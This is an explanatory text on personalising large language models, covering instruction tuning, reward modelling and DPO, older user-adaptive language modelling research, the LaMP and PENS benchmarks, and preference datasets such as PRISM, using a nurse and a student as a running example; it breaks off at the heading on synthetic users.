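# Personalising language models: adapting to individual users alongside instruction tuning and human feedback

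## How an assistant is trained, and where a user's information can enter

A large language model is a program that predicts text. An assistant such as ChatGPT is a language model that its developer has trained further to answer questions and carry out instructions. *Personalization of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Rossi and colleagues, 2024) defines personalisation as tailoring a system's output to the preferences, needs and characteristics of a user or a group of users. The usual training does not include this. Developers collect judgements from a fairly small number of people, train the model on those judgements, and give everyone the same model.

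Suppose a nurse and a physiology student both ask an assistant, "How does insulin lower blood sugar?" The nurse reads answers between patients on a hospital ward, so she needs only one sentence: insulin makes muscle and fat cells take up more glucose and makes the liver release less of it. The student has an exam coming and wants the mechanism in detail, so her answer should also cover the receptor, the transporter proteins that move to the cell surface, and the liver's storage of glucose as glycogen.

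Both answers are correct, so accuracy alone cannot choose between them. Zhang and colleagues put this in terms of sets. For any prompt there is a set of responses probable enough under the model to count as good, and inside it, for each user, a much smaller set of responses that also fit that user within some tolerance. For two users the smaller sets may not overlap at all. (Probability is a rough stand-in for quality, since a probable answer can still be false, but the picture of small and possibly separate sets holds without it.)

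### From a base model to an assistant

Training begins with next-token prediction. Software splits a very large body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Each training step adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that came next in the text. To write, the model picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and predicts again. A model trained only in this way is called a base model.

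A base model may not answer the insulin question at all. *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a chapter in Nathan Lambert's online textbook, the RLHF Book, gives the example of a base model that follows a question about the capital of France with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. A base model might likewise follow the insulin question with another question, such as "What are the symptoms of diabetes?"

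A base model has no single style. Its training text includes terse ward handbooks and long textbook chapters, and it can continue in either style if the preceding text establishes it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, observe that people with very different goals, priorities and skills produced this text, and that a developer will not want the model to imitate all of them. The later stages of training select from that variety, but they make the same selection for everyone, which is a problem for personalisation.

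Instruction tuning comes next. The developer collects examples of instructions with good responses and continues training with the same next-token loss, usually leaving out the instruction's tokens so that the model learns to produce only the responses. The classic account is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT from the base model GPT-3. This stage used about 13,000 prompts, some from OpenAI's customers and some from hired contractors, called labelers, who also wrote the responses. A labeler who received the insulin question would write one answer, at whatever length seemed right. The instructions asked labelers to infer what the writer of the prompt intended, but Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that labelers can get this wrong, since they are not the users who wrote the prompts.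 A labeler cannot get it right for both the nurse and the student, because their prompts are identical.

Instruction tuning also establishes a conversation format in which each message has a role: "user" for the person's messages, "assistant" for the model's, and "system" for an optional first message that the user normally does not see. Special tokens mark where each message starts and ends. Developers use the system message to give context, such as the date, or instructions on how the model should reply, and the model treats it as part of the text it continues.

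### The reward model

After instruction tuning, the model answers the question, but its answers vary in length, tone and accuracy from one sample to the next. People can often compare such answers more easily than they can write a good one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts by using these comparisons to train a reward model, which gives any response a score meant to reflect how much people would prefer it.

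Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers to rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of *K* responses contains *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs, so each prompt yields between 6 and 36 comparisons. Suppose the responses to the insulin question include the one-sentence answer, *a*, and the detailed answer, *b*, and the labeler ranks *b* higher. The reward model learns from this comparison. It starts as a copy of the instruction-tuned model, with a new last layer that outputs a single number *r* instead of token probabilities.

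The Bradley-Terry model, an older statistical model of paired comparisons, connects these numbers to the labeler's choices. It assigns each item a positive strength and takes the probability that a judge picks the first item to be its share of the two strengths combined. Writing each strength as an exponential, *e* to the power *r*, gives the form that RLHF uses:

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

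If two responses score the same, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is 50 per cent. A lead of 1 raises it to about 73 per cent, and a lead of 3 to about 95. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (the RLHF Book) that only the difference between scores matters, so adding the same constant to every score leaves each prediction unchanged. Training minimises −log σ(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected)) over all the pairs, which pushes the chosen response's score up relative to the rejected one's.

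The reward model's score, *r*(*x*, *y*), takes the prompt *x* and the response *y* as inputs, but not the user. The nurse would choose *a* and the student would choose *b*. Because the model gives each answer a single score, it cannot rank the two answers in both orders, so pooling the two judgements must fail at least one of the users.

OpenAI had some information about who sent each prompt. Ouyang and colleagues limited the dataset to 200 prompts per user ID and split it by user ID so that nobody's prompts appeared in both the training and the test data. But the reward model received only a prompt and a response, not the user ID. They also filtered personally identifiable information out of the training prompts, which is a sensible protection for customers but removes some of what a personalised model would use. They acknowledge that the procedure captures the preferences of "a specific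 group of people", mostly about 40 labelers and the researchers who instructed them.

### Reinforcement learning and the penalty

In the last stage, the language model that produces the responses is called the policy, written π, to distinguish it from the reward model that scores them. The policy receives the insulin question again, this time without a human answer or ranking, and writes a complete response. The reward model scores the response, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more probable. Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) as the algorithm, with about 31,000 customer prompts.

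Maximising the score alone would go wrong, because a reward model is reliable only on text resembling what it saw in training, and a policy that moves far enough away can earn high scores for poor answers. The objective therefore includes a penalty. It is the expected reward minus β times the divergence from a reference model, which is normally a frozen copy of the instruction-tuned model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

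The divergence here is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for a response to the reference model's, averaged over responses that the policy writes. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities move apart. The developer sets β. Lambert describes this as a choice between a large β, which keeps the policy near its starting point, and a small β, which gives the optimiser more freedom to increase reward.

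The policy that maximises this objective has an exact form. It gives each response a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Suppose that the reference model produces only answers *a* and *b*, each half of the time, and that the reward model scores the detailed answer *b* one point higher. The optimal policy then gives the detailed answer 55 per cent of the time with β = 5, 73 per cent with β = 1, and 98 per cent with β = 0.25. With β = 0.25, the nurse hardly ever gets his one-sentence answer, although the model gave it half of the time before this stage.

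Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which rearranges this formula to express the reward in terms of the policy. The reward becomes β times the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for a response and the reference model's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels out in the Bradley-Terry model, which uses only the difference between the two responses' rewards. The developer can therefore train the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, with an ordinary classification loss, and reach the same optimum without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

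DPO removes the separate reward model, but its preference pairs are still not linked to individual users. Training recipes have also grown considerably since InstructGPT. Lambert describes leading models of 2026 as going through many rounds of training, with large amounts of reinforcement learning on problems where a program can check the answer, and sometimes a final step that merges several specialist models into one. Training on checkable problems doesn't help a model adapt its answers to the nurse and the student, because the correct answer to a sum is the same for both.

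### Three places for the user

*A Survey of Personalized Large Language Models* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) defines a personalised model as one whose response depends on both the query and data about the user. That data might be attributes (such as age and occupation), past conversations with the assistant, documents and reviews the user wrote, or ratings. The survey groups methods by whether the data acts on the input, the model's weights, or the training objective.

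The input is the easiest place to reach, because nothing about the model has to change. A developer can store a user profile, a text or vector that describes the user's facts, preferences or past behaviour, and put it in front of the question. For the nurse the system message might read "The user is a ward nurse and wants answers of at most two sentences"; for the student it would ask for full mechanisms. Liu and colleagues write this as

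$$y = f\big(q \oplus \phi(C_u)\big)$$

where *q* is the query, *C*ᵤ is everything on file about user *u*, φ is whatever picks out or condenses the relevant part, and ⊕ joins the two before the model *f* responds. The function φ can be a summariser that writes a short profile, a search over old conversations, or a small network that turns the user's history into a vector. Commercial memory features, which carry notes about a user from one conversation to the next, work at this point too. The approach relies on the model's ability to use what it reads, and instruction tuning supplied that ability with no particular user in mind.

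A second possibility is to change the weights. Retraining a whole model for the nurse would be too expensive, so developers freeze it and train an adapter, a small set of added weights, most often by low-rank adaptation (LoRA). In the simplest version, the nurse and the student each have their own adapter, which the system loads at login. The nurse then gets a short answer to the insulin question and the student a long one, even with no profile attached to the question. Alternatively, all users can share one adapter that also receives a code for the current user, which combines this approach with the first.

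Changing the objective means changing what training counts as a good response. The reward takes the user as an additional argument and becomes *r*(*x*, *y*, *u*), a user-specific reward model, which can score the one-sentence answer higher when *u* is the nurse and lower when *u* is the student. This addresses the underlying problem but is not enough by itself. If a developer trains a single policy on this reward without giving it information about *u*, the policy can at best maximise the reward averaged over users, which depends only on the prompt and response. The policy must therefore also receive information about the user through its input or its weights, unless the developer uses the reward to steer each response as the model writes it. The three places are thus complementary, and many systems use more than one.

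### Individuals, groups and personas

In their survey, Zhang and colleagues reserve the word "personalisation" for training that fits a model to the preferences of particular users or groups. If a hospital trains a model on clinical text to make it more accurate about drugs, that is not personalisation, because every user gets the same improved model. For completeness, the survey also lists a level at which the model follows the preferences of the general public, which in practice is ordinary RLHF.

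Adapting to an individual nurse requires a record of his questions, his edits and the answers he rejected. Adapting to a group requires only enough data to identify him as a nurse, and the system then applies what nurses tend to like. Groups are attractive for a cold start, when a system has little or no data about a user. But group preferences can be wrong for individual members. Plenty of nurses want long answers, even if nurses tend to prefer short ones, and a nursing student belongs to both the nurse and student groups.

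Zhang and colleagues call adaptation to a group "persona-level" personalisation, but elsewhere a persona is often a character that the model plays. *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (Tseng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes role-playing, in which a developer assigns a persona to the model, from personalisation, in which the model serves the persona of its user. In the rest of the text, "group" means a set of users and "persona" means a character given to the assistant. For example, a system message in the RLHF Book tells a chatbot to always answer in the style of a pirate. This gives the assistant a persona, but the persona would be the same for the nurse and the student.

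## Writing as the user and answering for the user: two research traditions

Suppose the nurse has years of handover notes on the ward's computer. A predictive keyboard could use them to suggest the next word of the note he is typing, and an assistant could use them to tailor its answer to his question about insulin. The keyboard should produce what he would write, while the assistant should produce what he would like to read. People call both personalisation, but they need different training data and different tests, so a developer has to choose between these aims before choosing a method.

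Most early research on personalising language models pursued the first aim, writing as the user. It grew out of speech recognition, predictive typing and chatbots, and used far smaller models than those behind current assistants. Its results are therefore mainly of historical interest, although later systems use some of its ideas, such as representing each user with a vector.

### Mixing a general model with a personal one

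The simplest method keeps two models and averages their predictions. One is a general model that has learned from many people's text. The other is an n-gram model of the user's own text, which counts how often each word followed the one or two words before it. An n-gram model is crude, but it is cheap to train and store, and it can learn from little data. For each possible next word *w*, the system computes

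$$P(w) = \alpha\, P_{\text{personal}}(w) + (1-\alpha)\, P_{\text{global}}(w)$$

where α, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the personal model.

Suppose the nurse types "check her". In his notes the next word is often "sugars", so the personal model gives it a probability of 0.30, while the general model gives it 0.02. With α = 0.1, the mixture gives it 0.1 × 0.30 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.048, more than double the general model's probability. He seldom writes "temperature" there. If the personal model gives that word 0.01 and the general model 0.10, the mixture gives it 0.091, only slightly less than the general model does.

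The usual measure for such models is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text that it did not see in training. For a text of *N* words it is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(w_i)\Big)$$

and lower is better. A perplexity of 50 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing evenly among 50 words. If the nurse's test text consisted of one "sugars" and one "temperature", the mixture would reduce perplexity from 22.4 to 15.1.

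Real gains were much smaller. Shao, Mantravadi and colleagues (2020), in *Examination and Extension of Strategies for Improving Personalized Language Modeling via Interpolation*, tested the method on Reddit comments. Their general model, trained on about 10 billion tokens, was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads text one word at a time and keeps a running summary. They added an n-gram model for each of 3,265 users, trained on the user's comments from 2016 and tested on those from 2018.

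With α = 0.105 for everybody, perplexity improved for 67.3 per cent of users, and the average improvement was 2.5 per cent. Shao and colleagues then gave each user a separate α, making it smaller for people who used many words outside the model's 50,000-word vocabulary. This helped 80.1 per cent of users and raised the average improvement to 5.2 per cent. When they searched for the α that gave each user the lowest perplexity, the average improvement was 6.1 per cent, so further tuning of α could add little.

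Words outside the vocabulary also make perplexity easy to misread. The software replaces every such word with the same placeholder, and Reddit users misspell and invent words so often that a personal model learns to predict the placeholder. Its perplexity then falls, although a keyboard can't suggest a placeholder. To avoid rewarding these predictions, Shao and colleagues gave every unknown word a small fixed probability. They also report that Google used the same kind of mixture in Smart Compose, which suggests how to finish sentences in Gmail.

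### Putting the user inside a shared network

A second approach trains one network for everybody and gives it information about who is writing. Tseng, Lee and Lee (2015), in *Personalizing Universal Recurrent Neural Network Language Model with User Characteristic Features*, did this for speech recognition, where a recogniser proposes several transcriptions of a recording and a language model helps to choose among them. With permission from 42 Facebook users, they collected 2.4 million sentences by about 93,000 people from those users' posts and the posts visible through their accounts. A topic model, which describes a text as a mixture of subjects, turned each user's posts into a vector. The network received this vector with each word, so the same words could lead to different predictions for different people.

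One of their examples is the sentence "A bottle of milk can make 3 cups of latte". A network with no information about the user gave it a perplexity of 355. The perplexity fell to 152 when the network received the vector of someone who often posted about coffee, and rose to 604 with the vector of someone who never did.

Over the whole test set, user vectors reduced perplexity from 398 to 270. Tseng, Lee and Lee also report a figure of 165, but that version drew part of its vector from the sentence it was scoring, which a keyboard predicting the next word could not do. Speech recognition improved only modestly. The network got 40.2 per cent of words wrong with user vectors and 41.1 per cent without them, and results were slightly worse for nine of the 42 users. If reducing perplexity by about a third makes so little difference to speech recognition, users may find it hard to notice a 5 per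 cent improvement like the one on Reddit.

A user's vector can also be learned along with the network's weights instead of coming from a topic model. In *A Persona-Based Neural Conversation Model* (2016), Li, Galley and colleagues did this for about 74,000 Twitter users. Whenever the network mispredicted a word in someone's reply, training changed that person's vector a little. People who write alike end up with similar vectors, so the model can guess facts that a user hasn't stated. If one user has said that he lives in the UK, for example, the model can guess that another user who sounds equally British lives there too. Adding the vectors lowered perplexity from 47.2 to 42.2.

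A single vector for each user does not directly record that people use the same word differently. In *Exploring the Value of Personalized Word Embeddings*, Welch, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2020) found that the words closest to "health" included "insurance" and "reform" for one Reddit user, and "mental" and "professional" for another. For each word, they therefore learned a shared vector and a personal vector for each of 100 very active users. They added the two during training so that everyone's text could shape the shared vector, while the personal vector could capture how each user's usage differed from the norm. A language model then took both as input.

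Perplexity fell by 4.7 per cent, from 65.5 to 62.4, but rose to 66.7 when each user had only one vector. Part of the improvement came from having a larger model, since doubling the size of the shared vectors, without any personal information, reduced perplexity to 64.2. The method also used a lot of storage and data per user. Storing 100 numbers for each of 177,000 words took 17.7 million numbers per user, and every user in the study had written at least 49,000 posts.

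By 2023 researchers were adapting pretrained models instead of training small networks from scratch. In *PerPLM*, Oba, Yoshinaga and Toyoda (2023) worked mainly with BERT, which fills in missing words and does not write long text. They first trained it to fill in blanks in each writer's text, so that it learned what that person would write. They then trained it to classify that person's reviews as positive, neutral or negative, using the writer's own star ratings as the correct answers. In both stages, a writer-specific prompt, made of text or trained vectors, identified whose review the model was reading.

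On reviews by 500 users of Yelp, a site for rating restaurants, the second stage alone scored 76.3 out of 100 without any information about the writer. Adding a sample of the writer's text raised the score to 77.2, and adding a random string of tokens unique to the writer raised it to 77.6. The sample was no better than the random string, which suggests that the model mostly benefited from being able to tell the writers apart. Including the first stage raised both scores by more than a point. Oba and colleagues take this as evidence that knowing what someone would write helps to predict how that person judges a text. The result supports a link between the two aims, but the ordinary model did not get the same extra training on reviews, which may explain some of the gain.

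### Chatbots with a persona of their own

Much dialogue research gave the chatbot a persona rather than adapting its replies to the person asking, although its question-and-answer format seems closer to a modern assistant. Li and colleagues wanted to fix chatbots that contradicted themselves. A network trained on 25 million Twitter exchanges answered "I live in Los Angeles" to one question and "I live in Madrid" to the next, because it had learned from many people's replies without information about who wrote them. When given a vector representing one Twitter user, the chatbot replied more like that user, whoever was asking. Their stated goal was to emulate an individual's way of speaking.

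They asked judges to compare the chatbot's answers to pairs of related questions, such as which country and which city it lived in. Excluding ties, the judges found the version with user vectors more consistent in 56.7 per cent of cases. This was a sensible test of a stable character, but the nurse does not care whether his assistant gives consistent answers about itself.

One of Li and colleagues' models took the listener into account by combining the speaker's vector with the vector of the person addressed. They trained it on scripts from the television comedies *Friends* and *The Big Bang Theory*. Perplexity was 27.3 with no vectors, 25.4 with the speaker's vector and 25.0 with both, so adding the listener's vector helped very little. They suspect that there were too few scripts. In any case, the model was learning how Ross talks to Monica, which may not be how Monica would prefer him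 to talk to her.

Zhang, Dinan and colleagues (2018), in *Personalizing Dialogue Agents*, replaced the vectors with readable descriptions. Crowdworkers invented 1,155 characters and described each in at least five short sentences, such as "I am a vegetarian. I like swimming." Other workers were then randomly assigned characters and chatted in pairs while playing them. The resulting dataset, Persona-Chat, has 10,907 conversations.

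Zhang, Dinan and colleagues tested how often a profile-reading model could pick a speaker's actual next message from 20 candidates. It was right 31.8 per cent of the time with no profile, 50.9 per cent with the speaker's profile and 29.9 per cent with the listener's. Much of the benefit of the speaker's profile came from shared wording, since a paraphrased version gave only 35.4 per cent. They suggest the listener's profile didn't help because the workers in these conversations mostly talked about themselves. An assistant that answers for its user needs to use the listener's profile, and the conversations contained few examples of this.

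People who chatted with the models did not clearly prefer the ones with a profile either. Adding the best model's own profile raised its average consistency rating from 3.36 to 3.44 out of 5, while its engagingness rating fell from 3.88 to 3.50. The ratings varied so much between conversations that neither difference is strong evidence of an effect.

### LaMP and large language models

Salemi, Mysore and colleagues (2023), in *LaMP*, brought the older aim to large language models. LaMP is a benchmark, a standard set of tasks and scores for comparing methods. Its user profile is a list of past inputs and outputs:

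$$P_u = \{(x_{u1}, y_{u1}), (x_{u2}, y_{u2}), \ldots, (x_{um}, y_{um})\}$$

Each *x* is an input, such as a news article, and each *y* is an output that the user produced or approved, such as its headline. In each of the seven tasks, the model receives the user's profile and a new input, and must produce that user's output for it.

| Task | New input | Profile | Output to predict |
|---|---|---|---|
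| 1. Citation | A paper by the user | The user's papers | Which of two papers the user cited |
| 2. Film tagging | A film description | Films and the user's tags | One of 15 tags |
| 3. Product rating | A review by the user | The user's reviews and ratings | One to five stars |
| 4. News headline | An article by the user | The user's articles and headlines | The headline |
| 5. Scholarly title | An abstract by the user | The user's abstracts and titles | The title |
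| 6. Email subject | An email by the user | The user's emails and subject lines | The subject line |
| 7. Tweet paraphrasing | A tweet to reword | The user's tweets | The tweet in the user's style |

The benchmark divides its data in two ways. One puts different users in the training and test sets, to measure how well a method works for new users. The other tests on each user's most recent items and uses older ones as the profile, to measure how well the method works for existing users.

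The first three tasks require a choice or a rating, so they can be scored by accuracy or average error. The four writing tasks use ROUGE, which measures the overlap between the model's words and the user's. If a journalist wrote "Nurses vote to strike" and the model proposes "Hospital staff back walkout", the overlap is zero, although a reader might be equally happy with either. Salemi and colleagues acknowledge that such standard measures leave the user out of the evaluation and may not suit personalised text.

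Their system selected entries from the profile and gave them to the model with the new input. This improved results by an average of 23.5 per cent with a small model fine-tuned on each task, and by 12.2 per cent with large models that had not been fine-tuned this way. These averages need careful interpretation, particularly for the email task. For new users, the fine-tuned model scored 0.379 without a profile and 0.587 with the best profile entries. Adding a random email from any user raised the score to 0.473, and using one of the user's own emails, also chosen at random, raised it only slightly further, to 0.486. Most of the remaining gain came from choosing an earlier email relevant to the new one. Such an email may simply be about the same subject, so the score does not measure how much the model learned about the user's style.

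Salemi and colleagues point out that LaMP's headline-writing task personalises for authors, not readers. Ao, Wang and colleagues (2021) had built an earlier dataset, *PENS*, to give each reader of a news site a different headline for the same article. They trained their models on article clicks from 445,765 Microsoft News users. For the test, they asked 103 students to mark headlines that interested them, then to write the headline they would prefer for each of 200 other articles without seeing the original headline. Professional editors removed factually incorrect headlines. On average, about four students wrote headlines for each article, so the same article had several correct answers, depending on the reader.

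PENS is much closer to answering for the user, but it still scores the model by its overlap with something the user wrote. This works for headlines because a reader can write a short headline after reading the article. But the physiology student can't write her ideal explanation of insulin for a test set, because she is asking for it in order to learn.

LaMP is still in use. *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning* (2024) used it to test separate adapters for individual users, and *Less Is Personal* (2026) ran six of its tasks on the recent model Qwen3.5-9B, again scoring the writing tasks with ROUGE. Salemi and Zamani, who both worked on LaMP, have also moved towards answering for the user. Their *LaMP-QA* (2025) introduced a benchmark for long answers to a user's questions and found that giving the model personal context improved results by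 up to 39 per cent.

### Why good prediction can make a bad answer

The two traditions learn from different signals. To write as the nurse, a model needs only his text. It can train on every next word of a single sentence, which he wrote without extra effort. To answer for him, it needs his reactions to answers, which his handover notes don't contain. Each training example for this aim includes a question, at least one response and his reaction.

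Evaluation also differs between the two traditions. When a model writes as the nurse, perplexity or ROUGE can measure how closely it matches his actual words. When it answers his question about insulin, there is no such reference, because many answers could be good. Someone has to judge whether the answer suits him and separately check whether it is true.

The two traditions differ most in how they handle a user's mistakes. Suppose the student believes that insulin destroys glucose, and would finish the sentence "Insulin lowers blood sugar by" with "breaking it down" 60 per cent of the time and "moving it into cells" 10 per cent of the time. Over many such sentences, a model achieves the lowest possible perplexity on her text by matching those percentages exactly. It would then repeat her misconception in six answers out of ten, and more of her text would only make the match closer. Welch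 and colleagues warn of a related problem in predictive typing, where a model that adapts to a language learner may suggest that person's own errors and make them harder to unlearn.

Opinions raise the same difficulty. If the nurse asks for help with a letter opposing a new shift pattern, the letter should argue his side. But when he asks whether the pattern is likely to harm patients, a model that predicts what he would write will repeat his own view, whatever the evidence.

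Even an accurate model of someone's writing can favour the wrong words in an answer. In the mixture formula, a word the user has never written gets a personal probability close to zero, so with α = 0.1 it loses about a tenth of its general probability. An answer containing ten such words falls to roughly a third of its general probability. For the student, these words might include "transporter" and "glycogen", which she needs to learn for her exam. The model can also favour the wrong style. The nurse may write in abbreviations because he is in a hurry, but still want full sentences when he reads about an unfamiliar drug.

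These arguments are based on how the models work. None of the older studies had people ask a personalised model real questions and judge the answers, so they don't estimate how often the problem would occur. A user's writing may still help a model answer them, since it can reveal which language they speak, how much physiology they know and, as Oba and colleagues found, something about how they judge.

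Sometimes the same assistant has to serve both aims. If the nurse asks it to write to his manager about swapping Friday's shift, he probably wants the message to sound like him. If he then asks how long a dose of insulin lasts, he wants a correct answer that he can read between patients. The assistant cannot determine from his profile alone which aim applies.

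## Collecting data on users and checking that they differ enough

To give the nurse answers that suit him, and not just imitate his writing, a developer needs records of how he reacts to answers. Collecting them takes his time and is worthwhile only if users disagree. If he and the student liked the same answers, one shared model would serve them both.

### What each kind of feedback records

The easiest way to learn what users want is to ask them. The nurse can write "keep it to two sentences" once and have the system apply it to every question. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people write instructions like this and rate the importance of various qualities, then talk to language models and score the replies. Nearly everyone wanted factual, fluent and helpful answers, with average importance ratings of 86 to 89 out of 100, so those ratings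 barely distinguish users. The importance ratings also correlated only weakly with the reasons people later gave for preferring particular replies, perhaps partly because of the topics and the design of the task.

Stated preferences seem to last. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 of the participants two years later and showed them their old instructions. Among these participants, 92 per cent agreed that the instructions still reflected their preferences, although 47 per cent chose to edit them. This is a fairly lenient test, since people can easily agree with their own words.

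Reward models train on comparisons, which don't record how strong a preference was and cover only the answers on offer. If both answers are long, you can't tell from the nurse's choice that he wanted one sentence. Comparisons also reflect general habits of judgement, such as a preference for longer replies. In PRISM-X, each extra 100 characters in a model's first reply multiplied its odds of being chosen by 1.57.

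Ratings record how strongly a person prefers one answer to another. PRISM used a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" and stored its position as a score from 1 to 100, which participants could not see. A developer can turn ratings into a ranking but can't recover ratings from a ranking. However, using a slider takes more thought than choosing between two answers, and the extra effort adds noise. Two people may also give different scores to answers they like equally.

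Edits are more specific. If the nurse deletes three paragraphs and keeps the first sentence, the developer has both the answer the nurse rejected and the one he wanted. But people mostly edit text they intend to use, such as an email, and rarely edit an explanation they have just read. The developer can also mistake a factual correction for a change of style, and an answer may be unedited because nobody read it.

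A user's past texts don't show how they react to answers. Conversations with an assistant can, although the evidence is often indirect. Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *PersonaMem-v2*, point out that most users don't tell a chatbot what they like. Instead, they might ask it to polish an email that happens to mention what they eat. The same history may also include hypothetical questions and messages written by other people. If a nurse pastes in a patient's message, for example, a system could mistake the patient's diet for the nurse's.

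A developer can also record behaviour, such as which reply the user answers first and how much he writes. Kirk, Liu and colleagues let each participant talk to four models side by side. In 72 per cent of cases, participants said they would pay the most for the model they rated highest. Their behaviour matched these explicit judgements only about 30 to 39 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected by chance. A long conversation may mean that the user likes the model, or that its first answer failed.

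Users also find some ways of collecting data more acceptable than others. On a scale of 0 to 100, Kirk, Liu and colleagues' participants rated methods that rely on their explicit judgements at 74 on average, and methods that infer preferences from other data at 53. Participants rated chat history between the two. They thought it useful but felt that it gave them less control.

### Disagreement, consistency and the room for personalisation

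*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes measures for checking whether a dataset is worth personalising on. Disagreement between users is the share of answer pairs on which at least one user's choice differs from the others'. A stricter version counts only pairs on which at least 30 per cent of users disagree with the majority. Consistency within a user is how stable one person's choices are over time and in similar situations. The simplest way to measure it is to show a user the same pairs twice and count how often they make the same choice.

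Personalisation can improve accuracy by at most the gap between the best shared predictor, which makes the same prediction for everyone, and the limit set by users' own consistency. Suppose that users have settled preferences, and that they all agree on half of all pairs and split 60/40 on the rest. The best shared predictor always predicts the majority preference, so it is right 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 80 per cent of the time. A perfect personal predictor would always be right, which suggests a gap of 20 points.

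But a dataset contains choices, not settled preferences, and people sometimes misread an answer or click carelessly. Let *p* be the probability that a recorded choice reflects the settled preference, and assume that slips are independent and equally likely on every pair. A user repeats a choice when both attempts reflect the preference or when both miss it. If users repeat their choices 90 per cent of the time, then

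$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.9, \qquad p \approx 0.947$$

A perfect personal predictor therefore scores only about 95 per cent on recorded choices. The best shared predictor is right when it matches the user's preference and the user doesn't slip, or when it misses the preference and the user does slip. Its score is 0.80 × 0.947 + 0.20 × 0.053, or about 77 per cent, which is about 18 points below the personal predictor.

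More generally, if the shared predictor matches a fraction *s* of settled preferences and users repeat a fraction *c* of their choices, the same reasoning gives

$$\text{room} = (1-s)\sqrt{2c-1}$$

With *s* at 0.80, reducing *c* from 0.9 to 0.7 shrinks the gap to about 13 points. When *c* is 0.5, users are choosing at random and the gap is zero. The gap shrinks more when users disagree less. If they split 90/10 on the contested pairs, *s* rises to 0.95 and the gap is under 5 points, even with *c* at 0.9.

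The developer therefore needs to know *c*, but measuring it requires asking users the same question more than once, which preference datasets usually don't do. Dong and colleagues suggest that human consistency probably doesn't exceed 0.9. They base this on a rule of thumb for questionnaires, but that rule applies to a reliability coefficient, not to how often people repeat their choices, so the 0.9 limit is an assumption.

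PRISM-X offers a rough check. Participants both rated and ranked the same four conversations, and the two methods put a pair of models in the same order a little under 79 per cent of the time (from a Kendall correlation of 0.57). Using that rate of agreement for *c* in the example would reduce the gap to about 15 points. This is not a true retest, because people gave both judgements in one sitting, which probably makes the judgements more alike, and used different scales, which probably makes them less alike.

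### Datasets of real people

PRISM, which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues collected in late 2023, contains 8,011 conversations with 21 models. Up to four models answered each participant's opening message, and the highest-rated one continued the conversation, giving two replies at each turn. Participants scored 68,371 replies, or about 46 each. They were born in 75 countries, but all spoke English, and the sample leans towards White, Western and educated people.

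No model in PRISM satisfied everyone. Among the representative US sample, even the most popular model had only a 45 per cent chance of being someone's favourite in a set of up to four. That figure reflects more than disagreement between people, because participants wrote their own prompts and their scores contain noise. The models were also told to use no more than 50 words, so PRISM could hardly show that the student wants a much longer explanation than the nurse does.

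*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduced a larger dataset, Community Alignment. It has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and two-thirds of the comparisons are not in English. The median person made 67 comparisons, compared with 19 in PRISM. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same answers, so researchers can measure how much they disagree.

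The dataset was created because the answers that developers usually generate for people to compare can be too alike to reveal how their preferences differ. Zhang, Milli and colleagues give the example of users struggling with a loss. Some would prefer a reply that affirms their faith and others a secular one, but if the model produces only secular replies, comparing them cannot reveal this. The researchers drew sets of four answers from each of 21 models by independent random sampling, the usual method. On average, only 15 per cent of these sets included an answer that favoured traditional values. Asking a model to write four answers together that represent diverse values raised the average to 60 per cent.

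The choice of answers also affected what models could learn. Zhang, Milli and colleagues used PRISM's prompts and had an AI judge select the answer closer to a given value, such as tradition. Models fine-tuned on the usual answers beat their original versions on that value only about half of the time, while those fine-tuned on the more varied answers won about 70 to 90 per cent of the time. A low rate of disagreement may therefore be due to the answers on offer. But when researchers deliberately make answers different, users may disagree more than they would over ordinary replies.

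Reddit TL;DR, a dataset from 2020, asks which of two summaries of a Reddit post is better. It records who made each judgement, so Dong and colleagues could study the five annotators who had contributed most. They found some disagreement on 49 per cent of pairs and at least 30 per cent dissent on 27 per cent. Each annotator matched the majority's choice between 81 and 87 per cent of the time. (If the vote includes the annotator's own choice, this measure flatters the majority, since even five people choosing at random would each match it 69 per cent of the time.)

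Whether this leaves room for personalisation depends on how consistent the annotators are, which Dong and colleagues could not determine. If annotators repeat 90 per cent of their choices, a perfect personal predictor would score about 95 per cent, well above the score from predicting the majority's choice. If they repeat only 75 per cent, it would score about 85 per cent, which predicting the majority's choice already achieves for some annotators, and the apparent disagreement could be mostly noise. In Dong and colleagues' comparison of eight methods, personalisation gained little on this dataset.

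### Synthetic users

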